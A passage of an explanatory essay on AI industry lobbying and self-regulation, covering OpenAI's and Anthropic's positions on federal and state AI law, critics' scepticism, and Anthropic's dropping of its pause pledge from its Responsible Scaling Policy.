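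Large companies may also want rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Fortune (2026) discussed whether OpenAI was building such a "regulatory moat" when it asked California for more rules in August. Lehane's plan to exempt startups and small developers partly addresses this concern, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI at the frontier would still face the full cost of complying.

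Companies can also shape the law they ask for. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint covered preemption, the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than how to measure risks, set thresholds or establish independent assessors. If Congress passed the detailed parts and left the rest for later, companies could be freed from state rules before the federal ones were working.

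Anthropic's stated position leaves more room for state laws. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. But the draft bill Anthropic was pitching in October would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic's lobbying on actual bills will be better evidence of its position than either document.

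Critics also point out that the companies themselves have given up little. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do alone was let others watch it, which is not the same as slowing down. In November, however, Anthropic promised to slow down a little. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

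Outsiders can't easily check the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks it disclosed to investors before it listed its shares on November 19. The blogger accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a commercial risk and to the public as responsible leadership.

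In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with much of Amodei's plan but doubted that the proposed tests and audits would constrain AI companies. He also wrote that the companies had not given outside evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied to Amodei that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

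Casar's reply suggests a more useful test than guessing at motives. A company that really wants regulation would back a particular bill with penalties before legislators vote on it, and keep supporting it when amendments make it more expensive. OpenAI endorsed the four California bills after the legislature had passed them but while Newsom could still veto them, so its endorsement is only modest evidence that it wants regulation.

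Even sincere support from the companies would not remove all the pressure on governments. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress have followed Trump's lead and done little to regulate AI. A government that fears losing investment or falling behind China may hold back even if the companies ask it to act. Lehane and Amodei were mainly addressing American lawmakers, and neither essay shows that OpenAI or Anthropic would welcome the separate British law that Labour promised.

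### Anthropic's pause pledge

Governments that put off legislation, as Britain's has, often rely on voluntary commitments by companies instead. How well these commitments protect the public depends partly on how long companies keep them.

Anthropic made one of the best-known safety commitments in September 2023, when it pledged to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures, until those measures caught up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. On February 24, 2026, a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect without the pledge to pause.

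Anthropic mainly cited a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told Time magazine it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety, according to Firstpost. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit it had reached a danger threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause.

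The pledge was weaker than it sounded even before Anthropic removed it. A footnote in the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not arisen. It therefore gave up the pledge before having to choose between pausing and falling behind, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

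The collective action problem was also foreseeable. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, although it may have hoped that they would follow its example or that governments would act. To its credit, it dropped the commitment openly and explained why. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this more honest than silently breaking the commitment later.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But the company still mostly judges its own progress, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

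Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". InfoCom reports that he also argued the public could be in danger if even one company went back on its voluntary commitments. A company can drop a commitment far more easily than a government can repeal a law, because it doesn't need anyone's vote. Anthropic revised its policy five times between September 2023 and April 2026.
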